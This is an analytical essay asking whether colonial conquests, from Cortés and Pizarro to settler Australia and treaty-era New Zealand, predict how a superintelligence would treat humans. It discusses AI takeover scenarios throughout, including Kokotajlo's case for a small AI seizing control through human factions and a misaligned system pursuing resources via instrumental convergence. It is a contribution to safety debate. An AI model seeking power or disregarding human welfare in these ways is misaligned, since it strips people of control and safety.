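# What the colonial record can and cannot show about how a superintelligence would treat humans

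## How colonial conquest became an argument about AI

Over the past five centuries, when a society with better ships, weapons and organisation met a weaker one, the weaker one usually lost its land, its government and many of its people. Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this record that humans should expect bad treatment from an AI that outmatches them. They think a future AI system may surpass humanity by as much as the Spanish surpassed the Aztecs, or more.

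### The terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, including persuasion and military planning.

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that differ from those its makers intended. The mismatch can be slight, but the colonial comparison mostly concerns systems that give human welfare no weight. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he expects such a system to use the world's resources for its own ends, and that "we tend to die as a side effect".

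In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If this claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is right, a highly intelligent system could have no concern for people. The thesis leaves open which goals a system that humans build and train would probably end up with.

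Bostrom paired the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make steel both have a use for electricity, including the electricity that people now use.

Historians also distinguish two kinds of colonialism. In settler colonialism, the colonisers want the land for newcomers, so the people already there are in the way. In extractive colonialism, the colonisers want the local people's labour, taxes or trade, and so need them alive.

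### From Tasmania to Mars, and from Mars to machines

Writers compared aliens to colonisers long before anyone compared AI to them. H. G. Wells (1898), in *The Eve of the War*, the opening chapter of *The War of the Worlds*, has Martians planning to invade Earth because their own planet is cooling and dying. Before the invasion starts, the narrator asks readers not to judge them too harshly. Humans had destroyed the dodo, he says, and European immigrants had swept the Tasmanians out of existence in fifty years "in spite of their human likeness". (The total extinction is Wells's claim. Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today.)

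Wells's phrase about the Tasmanians, "in spite of their human likeness", already contains most of the later argument about AI. If looking human did not save the Tasmanians, people can expect even less mercy from a creature that sees them as they see monkeys or lemurs. The narrator makes no forecast from this, only the moral point that humans have no standing to complain. Wells called the Martian minds "unsympathetic" but gave them envy and a desperate need for somewhere to live. He removed a human trait that might have held the Martians back and kept two motives that drove human colonists. We can't assume that an AI would have the same combination.

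The physicist Stephen Hawking made the comparison famous in a 2010 television documentary. He said that a visit from aliens would go much as Columbus's landing in America had gone for the people already there (Heussner, 2010, *Stephen Hawking: Alien Contact Could Be Risky*, ABC News). He imagined advanced aliens as nomads looking for planets to conquer and colonise, reasoning that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see how intelligent life might turn out.

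That is a generalisation from one species to all intelligent life, and people in the field said so at the time. Jill Tarter, who directed the search for extraterrestrial signals at the SETI Institute, told Heussner that Hawking's opinion had no more authority on this than anyone else's. Ian O'Neill of Discovery News thought a friendly race just as likely. Hawking kept to his view and repeated the Columbus comparison in a later documentary, Live Science reported.

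He also applied the worry to machines. In 2014 Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent that if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly just wait, yet it was doing more or less that about AI. They complained that almost nobody was preparing, but did not mention Columbus. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, then discussed Hawking's warning about aliens alongside his warning that full AI could end the human race, and observed that together they could be a reason not to look for aliens or build superior machines.

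### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, asked how large an advantage an AI would need to take over the world. He looked for cases in which a small force with a modest advantage had beaten a huge one, and he found three, all conquests from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés allied with peoples who resented Aztec rule and entered the capital as a guest of the emperor, who was wary of him. He then took the emperor hostage and governed through him. When the city rebelled in 1520, the Spanish fought their way out with heavy losses. They returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and won. The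 Spanish later broke their treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, ambushed him, issued orders through him for months and then killed him. The Spanish then ruled through puppet emperors. One, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but could not retake the capital. The Spanish had complete control by 1572.

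Afonso de Albuquerque had more support from home, though he usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean and shut rivals out of its trade. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did. He had no help from plague or civil war. But he wanted less than the other two did, because he sought the ports and not the empires behind them.

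Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of this, but he doubts that it explains everything. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and sailed away, Kokotajlo thinks they would not have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that the conquistadors also had an edge in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

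He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, a limited lead in technology and cunning, little local knowledge and constant infighting. He therefore thinks a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people tend to think. One human faction could win with the help of AI advisers who could end up as the real rulers, so the takeover might not look like humans fighting robots.

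Kokotajlo opens by saying that he is not a historian, that he has not investigated the cases in detail, and that one set of cases may be suggestive but proves nothing about AI. After readers objected that he had underrated disease, he limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. He answers the charge of cherry-picking by explaining that he had predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that a similar story must exist elsewhere in the same period, went looking, and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. That is better than choosing three famous names, but because he was looking for another success, his search reveals little about how often small expeditions failed.

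The larger limit for this report is that Kokotajlo's argument is only about how the conquerors won. He mentions enslavement and the broken treaties, but his reasoning doesn't depend on them.

### The comparison in recent books and essays

*Genesis* (2024), a book on AI by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, brought the comparison to general readers. According to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025), one chapter opens with the Spanish in Mexico. The Aztecs seem to take the newcomers for gods, and their emperor meets them, accepts their advice, becomes their hostage and loses his empire. Kokotajlo had already called the story about gods a popular legend, which on his reading most Aztecs never took seriously. In the chapter, the conquest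 serves as a warning against letting a stronger party in and relying on its advice. In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, Francisco Lobo quotes the book's line that AI is arriving "like the conquistadors" to both excitement and mistrust, and goes further, suggesting that humans may be about to become a subjugated species.

When *Genesis* came out, Axios (2024) reported a second comparison from Schmidt, that humanity could become "the dog" to AI's human. Pets and the people of a conquered empire both lack power, but their lives are very different.

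*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which the economist James Miller says he wrote with extensive help from AI, is the fullest collection of cases. It lists thirteen ways in which a superintelligence could cause catastrophe and matches each with historical precedents. Power is one of the two main headings under which colonial cases appear. It covers Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the British in Australia, the European partition of Africa and the East India Company, a trading firm that acquired an army, collected taxes and came to govern much of India. In Miller's view, the weaker side's wishes stopped counting in all of these cases. He stresses that this requires only an imbalance that the weaker side cannot reverse, not hostility.

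He lists the Congo Free State and the sugar plantations of the Caribbean under suffering. In the Congo, a colonial administration rewarded its agents for rubber and ivory, which led to forced labour, mutilation and a collapse in population. The system held on to the conquered people because they were useful, which ought to worry anyone who hopes that an AI would treat humans well because it needed them.

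Miller's catalogue is good evidence that stronger parties have done these things repeatedly, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, since he chose every entry because it ended in harm.

### Could it, would it, and what then?

These writers are answering different questions, and "AI conquest" is a loose enough phrase to cover all of them.

Kokotajlo asks whether a stronger agent would be capable of taking over. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explicitly separates this question from the debate over whether AI systems would form motives of their own. He supposes that they do try to overthrow humanity and asks how things would go.

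Cortés's victory does not help us decide whether an AI would want anything that requires conquest. The usual argument that it would is instrumental convergence, the idea that control over resources is useful for nearly any goal.

Another question is how the stronger agent treats the people it has beaten. It could kill them, force them to work, neglect them, trade with them, keep them like Schmidt's dog, or leave them a small part of the world.

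Someone can think an AI takeover fairly likely and extermination unlikely, and at least one set of estimates fits that view. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collected classes of past events to which the arrival of superhuman AI might belong, and used their frequencies as starting estimates for the period to 2070. His estimates of the share of current human resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. His estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. He calls the exercise rough, and it involves many judgement calls. His classes include the effect of humans on other species, the power of governments and companies, and past inventions, but not colonial conquest, so his figures are not evidence about how human conquerors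 behaved.

Miller's *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* also separates the question of whether humans could prevent a takeover from the question of how a superintelligence would treat them. Miller is far from confident that humans could prevent a takeover, and he puts humanity's chance of survival at between 10% and 40%. He thinks the best hope is that even a misaligned superintelligence would see some practical benefit in preserving people and sharing a small part of the universe's resources with them.

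The discussion below covers how a superintelligence would treat humans. It covers motive only where motive determines treatment, as when a desire for land both starts a conquest and makes the inhabitants an obstacle. A superintelligence's ability to overpower humans is assumed for the sake of argument.

### What conquerors and conquered had in common

The colonial record is an awkward guide to how a superintelligence would treat humans, because the colonizers and the colonized were both human. They shared at least three things that an AI might not share with anyone.

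Colonizers and the people they colonized belonged to the same species. They could learn each other's languages and have children together, and they needed the same farmland and water. An AI would not need crops, though it might want the land for something else.

Colonial conquerors, including Pizarro's soldiers, had the same evolved psychology as the people they conquered, which included empathy and guilt as well as greed, fear, and a desire for revenge and status.

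Conquerors could gain from trade because the people they conquered had labour, skills, goods and local knowledge that they wanted. Cortés could not have won without his allies, but afterwards he could do without their goodwill, and the Spanish broke their treaties with them. A superintelligence that did every kind of work better and more cheaply than people might stop needing their goodwill sooner, or it might still find something worth buying from them.

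Each of these shared traits held some conquerors back and spurred others on, so removing them could make the outcome better or worse. If the traits mainly protected the weaker side, the colonial record is a best case, and agents without them would treat humans at least as badly as conquerors treated the conquered. If the traits mainly did the damage, the record is a worst case, and an AI with no greed or grudges would treat humans no worse than that. The psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence, gives some support to the worst-case reading. The record may also set no limit in either direction, because removing the traits changes too much at once. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, doesn't settle the question, because it allows an AI to become more capable without acquiring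 either compassion or cruelty.

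## Whether human conquerors set a best case or a worst case

People who draw opposite lessons from colonial conquest mostly agree about what happened but disagree about whether the conquerors' human traits did more to restrain them or to drive them on.

### The two arguments

On the best-case argument, the colonial record is about the most that humans could hope for from a superintelligence that gave their welfare no weight:

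1. Conquerors could feel for the people they conquered, talk with them, marry them and trade with them.
2. Each of these abilities gave conquerors some reason to hold back.
3. Conquerors usually took the land and the power anyway.
4. A misaligned superintelligence might have none of these reasons to hold back.
5. So it would treat humans at least as badly as conquerors treated the conquered.

The worst-case argument takes the same record as an upper limit on the harm:

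1. Greed, status-seeking, fear, revenge and population pressure drove colonial conquest.
2. Humans have these drives because evolution favoured ancestors who outcompeted their rivals.
3. An AI comes out of design and training, so it need not have any of them.
4. So a superintelligence would treat humans no worse than conquerors treated the conquered, and perhaps far better.

Both arguments depend on an extra premise. The best-case argument removes the restraints but assumes that something still pushes the AI to take land and power. The worst-case argument removes the drives but assumes that the restraints remain, or that they never mattered much. But natural selection produced human empathy as well as greed, so an AI that lacks greed because it never evolved may lack empathy for the same reason.

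An AI might also keep some of what is on these lists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that, unlike with real aliens, people get to build this new kind of mind, and he expects AI systems to seem human because people will train them to. He thinks that a sufficiently advanced one would understand a person better than any friend or therapist could. Such a system could certainly talk with humans, so step 4 of the best-case argument overstates the difference on that point. (Whether understanding people would make it any kinder is much less clear.)

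### Pinker's objection

Pinker has made the worst-case argument several times in nearly the same words. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science extract from one of his books, he rejects the inference that because humans domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, a very intelligent AI would do the same to humans.

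Pinker thinks this confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, which is a competition, so in human brains reasoning comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. A system that people designed could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who happily barbecue themselves for humans to eat. He writes that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors". *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay by Pinker, repeats the passage with "megalomaniacs" in place of "conquistadors".

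In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker says that his distinction between intelligence and goals is what AI writers call the orthogonality thesis, and he traces it to the philosopher David Hume. He therefore accepts the claim that worries many of his opponents. The thesis supports both their argument that a brilliant system need not be kind and his argument that it need not be a conqueror.

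This seems to me a good objection to anyone who reasons from intelligence alone.

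## What comparative history shows about when conquerors spared, used or removed people

Conquerors everywhere had much the same human drives and sympathies, but they treated conquered people very differently from place to place. Human nature can't explain those differences, so historians look to the circumstances.

To explain why conquerors spared, used or removed people, historians compare cases that were alike in most ways but turned out differently, such as two colonies of the same empire. They then look for what else set the cases apart. If an empire signed a treaty with one people and ignored their neighbours, the empire's culture can't be the whole explanation. But any two colonies differ in many ways, so a single comparison usually leaves several possible explanations. Officials in one colony also often knew what had happened in another, so the cases aren't independent.

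### Wolfe on land and labour

Patrick Wolfe made the most influential generalisation in this field in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). He argued that settler colonialism has a "logic of elimination", meaning that newcomers try to dissolve the native society and build their own on the land they have seized.

The reason is economic. Unlike extractive colonisers, settlers can do without the local people, whom Wolfe called "superfluous" to the settler economy in a 1999 book. Davies (2023) observes in *The World Turned Outside In* that this makes settlers immune to strikes. Refusing to work gives people no leverage over settlers who don't need their labour. Wolfe concluded that local people could fight back only on the level of ideology, which means contesting what settlers believe about themselves and their right to the land.

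"Elimination" is broader than killing. Wolfe distinguished it from genocide, although he thought it had sometimes taken that form. According to Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, scholars who follow Wolfe also count expulsion, confinement and assimilation as elimination. They include assimilation because a people absorbed into settler society no longer has a separate claim to the land.

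This reasoning applies to AI more easily than most colonial history does. A superintelligence that did not need human labour would be in the settlers' position, so people could not bargain with it by withholding their labour. They could still appeal to its values, but a misaligned system might have none that helped them.

### Settlers who exploited, and exploiters who eliminated

Wolfe's critics dispute how widely his theory applies. Davies calls it a "bad abstraction from an Australian model" and thinks it did not fit even Australia well. In *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (2020), Englert argues that settler colonies have both eliminated and exploited local people, and that some moved from one to the other. A shorter version, *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (Developing Economics, 2020), gives the examples of Algeria, South Africa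 and Mexico, where Europeans came to stay and their colonies developed mainly by exploiting local people.

Scholars in Wolfe's tradition have tended to leave such places out. Schayegh points out that they usually reserve the term "settler colony" for places where the settlers became the majority and gained independence. Wolfe himself classed South Africa as a colony with settlers, which put it outside the theory. Schayegh also reviewed 243 articles that the field's main journal published between 2011 and 2021, and found that 84% dealt with Israel and Palestine, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. This is a serious problem for using the theory as a forecast, because if a colony counts only when newcomers replaced the local people, the link between settlers and replacement is partly true by definition.

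Colonisers who wanted labour also killed huge numbers of people. Schayegh puts the death toll in the Congo Free State at several hundred thousand, perhaps millions. Many other colonial governments in Africa forced people to build roads and other public works into the 1930s, and the work shortened their lives. The same governments fought sleeping sickness, mainly because they wanted workers. Schayegh concludes that rulers who keep people alive to exploit them regard those people as ultimately dispensable.

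*Extractive Labor*, a comparison of early colonial Peru with what became the United States, argues that colonial elites extracted value by using up workers' lives, so killing and exploiting were often the same process. In the Chaco, a lowland region of South America, the state forced Indigenous hunter-gatherers into farm work, and they could not travel safely without a pass from a settler boss or an administrator. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *On Exterminability* describes the aim as eliminating them as "Indians" while saving them as a workforce.

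Colonists who were short of labour sometimes used convicts, enslaved Africans, or indentured workers from India and China, whose contracts bound them to an employer for years, instead of local people. Being useful therefore protected a local population only as long as nobody else could do the work as cheaply.

Wolfe's distinction explains what colonisers had reason to do, but it is a poor guide to how well they treated people. Needing labour gave rulers a reason to preserve a population, but much less reason to care about any one worker, whom they could replace. If an AI needed people for some task, it would have the same limited reason to keep some of them alive, and it might lose even that once it could build machines to do the work.

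### Australia and New Zealand

Britain treated two neighbouring territories, Australia and New Zealand, very differently. In 1788 it founded a convict colony in Australia without buying land or asking for consent. In 1840 it signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many of the Māori chiefs of New Zealand. The treaty made Māori British subjects and recognised their land rights, though the chiefs gave up much more sovereignty in the English text than in the Māori one.

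The Australian policy is usually called terra nullius, or land belonging to no one. The historian Gareth Knapman explains in Honest History's *Bain Attwood on the not so terra nullius* (2021) that nobody used the term before the 1890s, so officials in 1788 can't have been applying a rule by that name. They were used to seeking consent or buying land. In 1768 the government told James Cook to take possession of inhabited country only "with the consent of the natives". When it needed somewhere to send convicts in the 1780s, it first tried to buy an island in the Gambia River from a local chief.

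The British dropped this habit in Australia and returned to it in New Zealand. The law professor Stuart Banner compared eight Pacific regions in *Possessing the Pacific*, and Lorincz (2008), reviewing the book, describes two of his explanations. One is that the British associated property with cultivation. They respected the neat rows and reed fences of Māori fields, but thought that Aboriginal people, who hunted and gathered, had no claim to the soil. The other is that the first British settlers in New Zealand were private individuals who could not have fought off Māori attacks and found it safer to negotiate, while in Australia the government sent an armed expedition. The naturalist Joseph Banks, who had sailed with Cook, had assured a government committee that the local people would not be able to stop 500 men from settling.

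Claire Zabel's *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a forum post written partly with AI in mind, describes further differences between Māori and Aboriginal Australians. By 1840 Māori had acquired firearms through trade, and they built sophisticated fortifications and could field larger forces than Aboriginal groups could. They also had chiefs with the standing to negotiate and more to offer as trading partners. Opinion in Britain had changed too: Parliament had ended slavery in most of the empire, a religious humanitarian movement had taken up the cause of colonised peoples, and the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment. Economic motives competed with the humanitarian ones, according to Massey University Press' *Extract from Becoming Aotearoa*.

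The two cases differ in at least six ways, and comparing them can't by itself separate the effects of those differences. Other Pacific colonies help a little.

Humanitarians had an easier time influencing land policy where the settlers' own interests supported their cause. In Australia, missionaries, lawyers, journalists and even members of Parliament attacked the land policy for decades without changing it. Lorincz explains that they failed because farmers already held land under the policy and their titles depended on it. In New Zealand, by contrast, the early settlers had bought their land from Māori, so they wanted the Crown to recognise Māori as the rightful sellers.

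James Douglas, who ran the early colony of British Columbia, was half black, had an Indigenous wife, and cared more than most about the people he governed. He stopped recognising Indigenous title to the land because he wanted to settle Indigenous people in villages, sell the rest of the land and invest the proceeds for their benefit. His successors kept the policy and the legal precedent he had set, but did not share his concern for the people affected.

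Political organisation seems to have mattered as well. Tongans and Fijians both farmed, and Europeans first came to both places as private individuals, a few at a time. Tonga's central authority let foreigners lease land but not buy it. Fiji had many chiefs, some of whom sold land outright, and by 1870 colonists held much of the farmland. Lorincz objects that Fiji is about twenty times larger, which may be why it attracted enough settlers to cause trouble. After Britain took over Fiji, the governor, Sir Arthur Gordon, rejected almost two-thirds of the colonists' land claims. He recognised Fijians as the owners of nearly all the land they had not sold, though a different governor might have done the opposite.

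Lorincz suspects that military strength mattered more than Banner allows. American settlers in California refused to recognise native land rights even though Americans had dealt with Indigenous peoples for centuries, so ignorance can't have been the main reason for taking land. The historian Bain Attwood, whose *Empire and the Making of Native Title* compares Australia and New Zealand, also gives power a large role. He thinks the colonial government in New South Wales never saw a need to negotiate because it was well armed and faced no strong rival. Knapman finds this too materialist. He points to Penang in Malaya, which the British settled two years before Sydney and described as "uncultivated and uninhabited" although people lived there. He thinks British officials would not have bothered to say that unless legal ideas had some influence on them.

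Attwood describes the process as "halting, contingent and ultimately reliant on a large degree of chance", according to Quillette's *Stealing Australia and Buying New Zealand* (2025). Australian Book Review's *Protection vs Native Title* (2021) credits other good historians of the subject with the same emphasis on contingency. If they are right, New Zealand could have ended up like Australia under much the same conditions, and this one pair of cases doesn't support a general law of conquest.

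### What the treaty was worth

Under the treaty, only the Crown could buy Māori land. Officials said this protected Māori from swindlers, but it also removed competing buyers, so the government could pay low prices and resell to settlers at a large profit. It bought two-thirds of New Zealand this way, according to Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau*.

In the early 1860s Māori still controlled most of the North Island, as the maps in Te Ara's *Māori land in the North Island, 1860–1939* show. Tribes there had seen what happened in the South Island, and they united around a Māori king to stop further land sales. The government confiscated huge areas and set up a Native Land Court to turn tribal land into individual titles. Some supporters believed individual titles would make Māori richer and give them the vote. But any one person could drag a whole tribe into court, and anyone who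 stayed away risked losing everything. The costs of surveys, lawyers and lodging often equalled or exceeded the land's value. Lorincz calls the result "conquest through laws". When Māori fought, Britain needed more than ten thousand imperial troops to defeat them. By 1920 Māori owned about 8% of the country.

In Australia a 1976 statute gave Aboriginal groups in the Northern Territory title to some of their land, but the courts did not recognise native title until 1992, when the High Court rejected terra nullius in the Mabo case. Later settlements have been modest. According to Quillette, the Noongar people claimed 200,000 square kilometres of Western Australia, including Perth, and after decades received about 3,200 square kilometres (1.6% of the land they claimed) and around A$800 million.

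The Māori and Aboriginal Australian populations both collapsed. By the usual estimates, the number of Māori fell from about 100,000 when Cook arrived in 1769 to a little over 40,000 in the 1890s. Estimates of the Aboriginal Australian population in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than a million, and fewer than 100,000 were left by the early twentieth century. On those figures, the Māori population fell by more than half and the Aboriginal Australian population by at least two-thirds, possibly by over nine-tenths. The decline seems to have been worse in Australia, but the uncertainty about the 1788 population makes it hard to tell how much worse.

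Their leverage won Māori better terms, several decades of delay and a legal claim that survived. The claim became valuable much later. Since 1975 a permanent tribunal has investigated breaches of the treaty, because the settlers' descendants came to accept that a promise from 1840 still bound them. A treaty with a superintelligence would need similar acceptance to keep protecting people after they had lost the power to enforce it.

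### Tlaxcala and the Mexica

A comparison within Mexico holds even more constant. The Mexica, usually called Aztecs, and the Tlaxcalans were neighbours and old enemies who met the same conqueror in the same years and suffered the same diseases. The Mexica ended up fighting Cortés, while the Tlaxcalans sheltered his men after their retreat in 1520 and supplied many of his native warriors.

The Mexica lost their empire in the Spanish conquest. The Spanish also broke their treaties, but they left at least one ally, the Tlaxcalans, with privileges that others lacked. Zabel writes that the Tlaxcalans got somewhat better jobs than other Indigenous groups, along with exemptions from tribute, the right to bear arms and permission to keep their original names. The Spanish did not reliably honour the tribute exemption, but Tlaxcala kept its own Indigenous council under the Spanish Crown until Mexico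 became independent in 1821.

If the other peoples of Mexico had also allied with Cortés early, they might not have done as well as his actual early allies. Zabel raises the possibility that the rewards were zero-sum, and there is good reason to think they partly were. Cortés needed allies because he had powerful enemies, so if everyone had joined him, no single ally would have been worth much to him.

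One reader replied to Zabel that quick alliance looks like a robust strategy, since the Spanish did not come to commit genocide and had a legalistic culture. Zabel disagreed, arguing that the Spanish wanted gold and then rule over people they could force to mine and labour, and that the Mexica could hardly have known how legalistic the strangers were, especially when Cortés was acting without his king's approval. Both have a point. The legal culture probably helps explain why the Tlaxcalans kept anything after 1521, when Cortés needed them much less. They could petition a distant king, and kings had their own reasons to reward loyalty.

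The comparison is also limited in what it can show about strategy. Tenochtitlán was the rich capital of an empire, and the Spanish would have wanted it whatever its rulers did, so the Mexica could not have gained the Tlaxcalans' position as Spanish allies by choosing differently.

### Disease

Epidemics complicate every comparison that uses death tolls. Smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa reached peoples with no previous exposure to them. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from under 10 million to more than 100 million, so nobody knows how many died. Many scholars estimate that the population fell by around 80% to 90% or more over the next century or so, and most think disease was the largest single cause.

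Spanish rule made the losses from disease worse, though. People whom the Spanish had moved into crowded settlements caught infections more easily. Those who spent the planting season working in a mine or on someone else's land had less to eat, and hunger made them more likely to die of illness. Forced labour also separated men from their families, so people had fewer children, which made it harder for populations to recover between epidemics. Historians still disagree about how many deaths to attribute to disease and how many to the conditions that colonisers created. Since each made the other worse, there may be no clear way to separate them.

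Disease does not fully explain the conquests either. Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months when smallpox arrived, according to *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, a forum post. The epidemic also killed leaders and ordinary people in Tlaxcala, so it weakened his allies as well as his enemies.

The number of dead is poor evidence of what conquerors wanted, and this is the main difficulty in drawing lessons about AI from colonial history. The Spanish in Mexico needed workers, but disease killed many of the people they meant to exploit, so the death toll alone would suggest that they were trying to exterminate them. Colonisers who wanted empty land could let disease kill people they might otherwise have removed by force, and would look less murderous than they were.

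Disease also changed how conquerors behaved, because it weakened the bargaining position of the people they faced. When American officials came to make treaties in Oregon and Washington in the 1850s, epidemics had already devastated the tribes there. Lorincz reports that the officials offered few concessions because they knew the tribes were weakening every year while the colonists grew stronger. In Alaska, which the United States bought in 1867, officials assumed that the native population would keep shrinking and made no land policy. Harsh treatment in such places may have resulted as much from the population's collapse as from the colonisers' original aims.

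But the epidemics may be a closer parallel than the battles to Soares's fear that people would die as a side effect of an AI's plans. Colonisers spread most of the diseases unintentionally, and millions died. Whether an AI would have similar side effects depends on what it would do to the air, water and farmland that people need, and history provides no evidence about that.

### Zabel's advice to the weaker side

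Zabel draws practical lessons from these cases for anyone about to meet a stronger power. She thinks they do better if the gap in technology is small and they close it quickly. They should also coordinate well and make it obvious that they could hurt the newcomers' interests, without violence that invites reprisals. They do better, too, if they are worth more as trading partners than as victims, if they understand the newcomers' language and factions, and if the newcomers are not expansionist. Zabel doesn't claim much authority for the list. She had read a novel about the Aztecs and some history, discussed the rest with AI models, and asked historians to comment.

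Their work supports her best on leverage, where Attwood and Lorincz give similar explanations. It mostly supports her on coordination too, since Banner's cases suggest that better-organised peoples generally protected their interests better. But when the Māori tribes united to stop land sales, the government responded by successfully using the Native Land Court to break their unity.

Adopting the newcomers' ways helped some people more than others. Before the United States annexed Hawaii, the native elite worked with settlers to introduce Western-style land titles, partly because they feared annexation. The Americans later respected all the titles except the monarch's. The chiefs had filed claims to their land and did fairly well, but most commoners had not filed. The reform saved some people's property and left others with none, which is easy to miss if one asks only how "the Hawaiians"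 fared.

The colonial record gives only weak support to the advice that people should make themselves valuable to a stronger power. Māori and Tlaxcalans got better terms by being useful while they could still refuse to cooperate, but in the Congo Free State people were forced to work because their labour was useful. Good treatment seems to depend on whether people can withhold what the other side wants.

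All this advice also assumes a familiar kind of opponent. Māori could learn to use muskets within a few years because muskets were made for human hands. People facing a superintelligence could not copy its abilities so directly, although they might use other AI systems to narrow the gap. Studying its customs might reveal little about its goals, and if it foresaw their plans, it could act before they had organised. Zabel says that the cases differ from AI in many important ways, and her main conclusion is that even with hundreds of years of hindsight, it is very hard to say what the Mexica should have done.

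### The case that history doesn't contain

The comparisons suggest that human conquerors tended to let people keep more when they needed those people's labour or cooperation, when taking everything by force would have been expensive, and when those people acted together. These conditions usually slowed the losses but didn't prevent them. Of the peoples Banner studied, only the Tongans and perhaps the Fijians seem to have escaped large-scale injustice.

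The colonial record could test what a superintelligence might do only if it included conquerors who had no use for the people they conquered and no human feelings about them. No colony comes close, not even Australia, the model for Wolfe's theory. Cattle owners in the Northern Territory employed Aboriginal stockmen, and in 1966 a group of these stockmen, the Gurindji, went on strike for equal pay. Schayegh notes that they succeeded with the help of trade unions. The strike could work because the owners needed the stockmen's labour and other Australians were willing to take their side.

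## What statistics show about purchase, taxation and seizure

Economists have tried to narrow down the explanations for conquerors' behavior using data on treaties, battles, prices and settlers per square mile. Most of this work is about the United States, because the federal government recorded the land it acquired from Indigenous nations.

### How much Europeans traded with Native Americans

In an online exchange about whether a superintelligence would bother to trade with people, one AI writer argued that it would not, claiming that "we didn't trade much with Native Americans". A reader called this wildly mistaken and listed the fur trade, the deerskin trade, colonists' purchases of large tracts of land, and wampum, the shell beads that were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The writer replied that trade was still minor compared with theft.

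Colonists did trade with Native people. The Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Cree and other hunters from 1670 onwards, and it had too few employees to catch the animals itself. In the early eighteenth century South Carolina exported tens of thousands of deerskins a year, mostly from Native hunters. Americans also paid for land, spending about $800 million on it by the twentieth century, according to an essay by the economist Thomas DiLorenzo for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank.

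That was only about 40 cents an acre for the roughly 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous United States, and for decades the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre when it resold land. Some sales were far worse. DiLorenzo reports that the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre, and that the government then failed to pay as agreed. In 1862, the Santee were hungry after a crop failure and thousands of settlers were moving in, so they tried to take the land back. The army defeated them within about a month and hanged 38 men.

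What people were trading mattered a great deal. They could sell furs for generations, and fur traders needed hunters to stay on the land. But they could sell a valley only once, and a farmer who had bought it wanted the hunters off it.

### Why fight if both sides lose by fighting?

War kills people and costs money on both sides, so there should usually be some price for a piece of land that would leave both better off than fighting over it. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) presents an economic model to explain why Americans and Indigenous nations fought anyway.

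Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, explains the model in words. Suppose that settlers have moved onto land that a nation claims. Each side compares what it expects from fighting with what it expects from negotiating:

- The nation's gain from negotiating is its cost of fighting, minus its cost of negotiating, minus the value of the land it would win back by fighting.
- The settlers' gain from negotiating is their cost of fighting, minus their cost of negotiating, plus the value of the land they would lose by fighting.

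(Benson's wording adds the value of the nation's regained land, but his predictions follow only if it is subtracted.) If the two gains add up to more than zero, a deal is possible, even if one side would rather fight, because the other can pay it not to.

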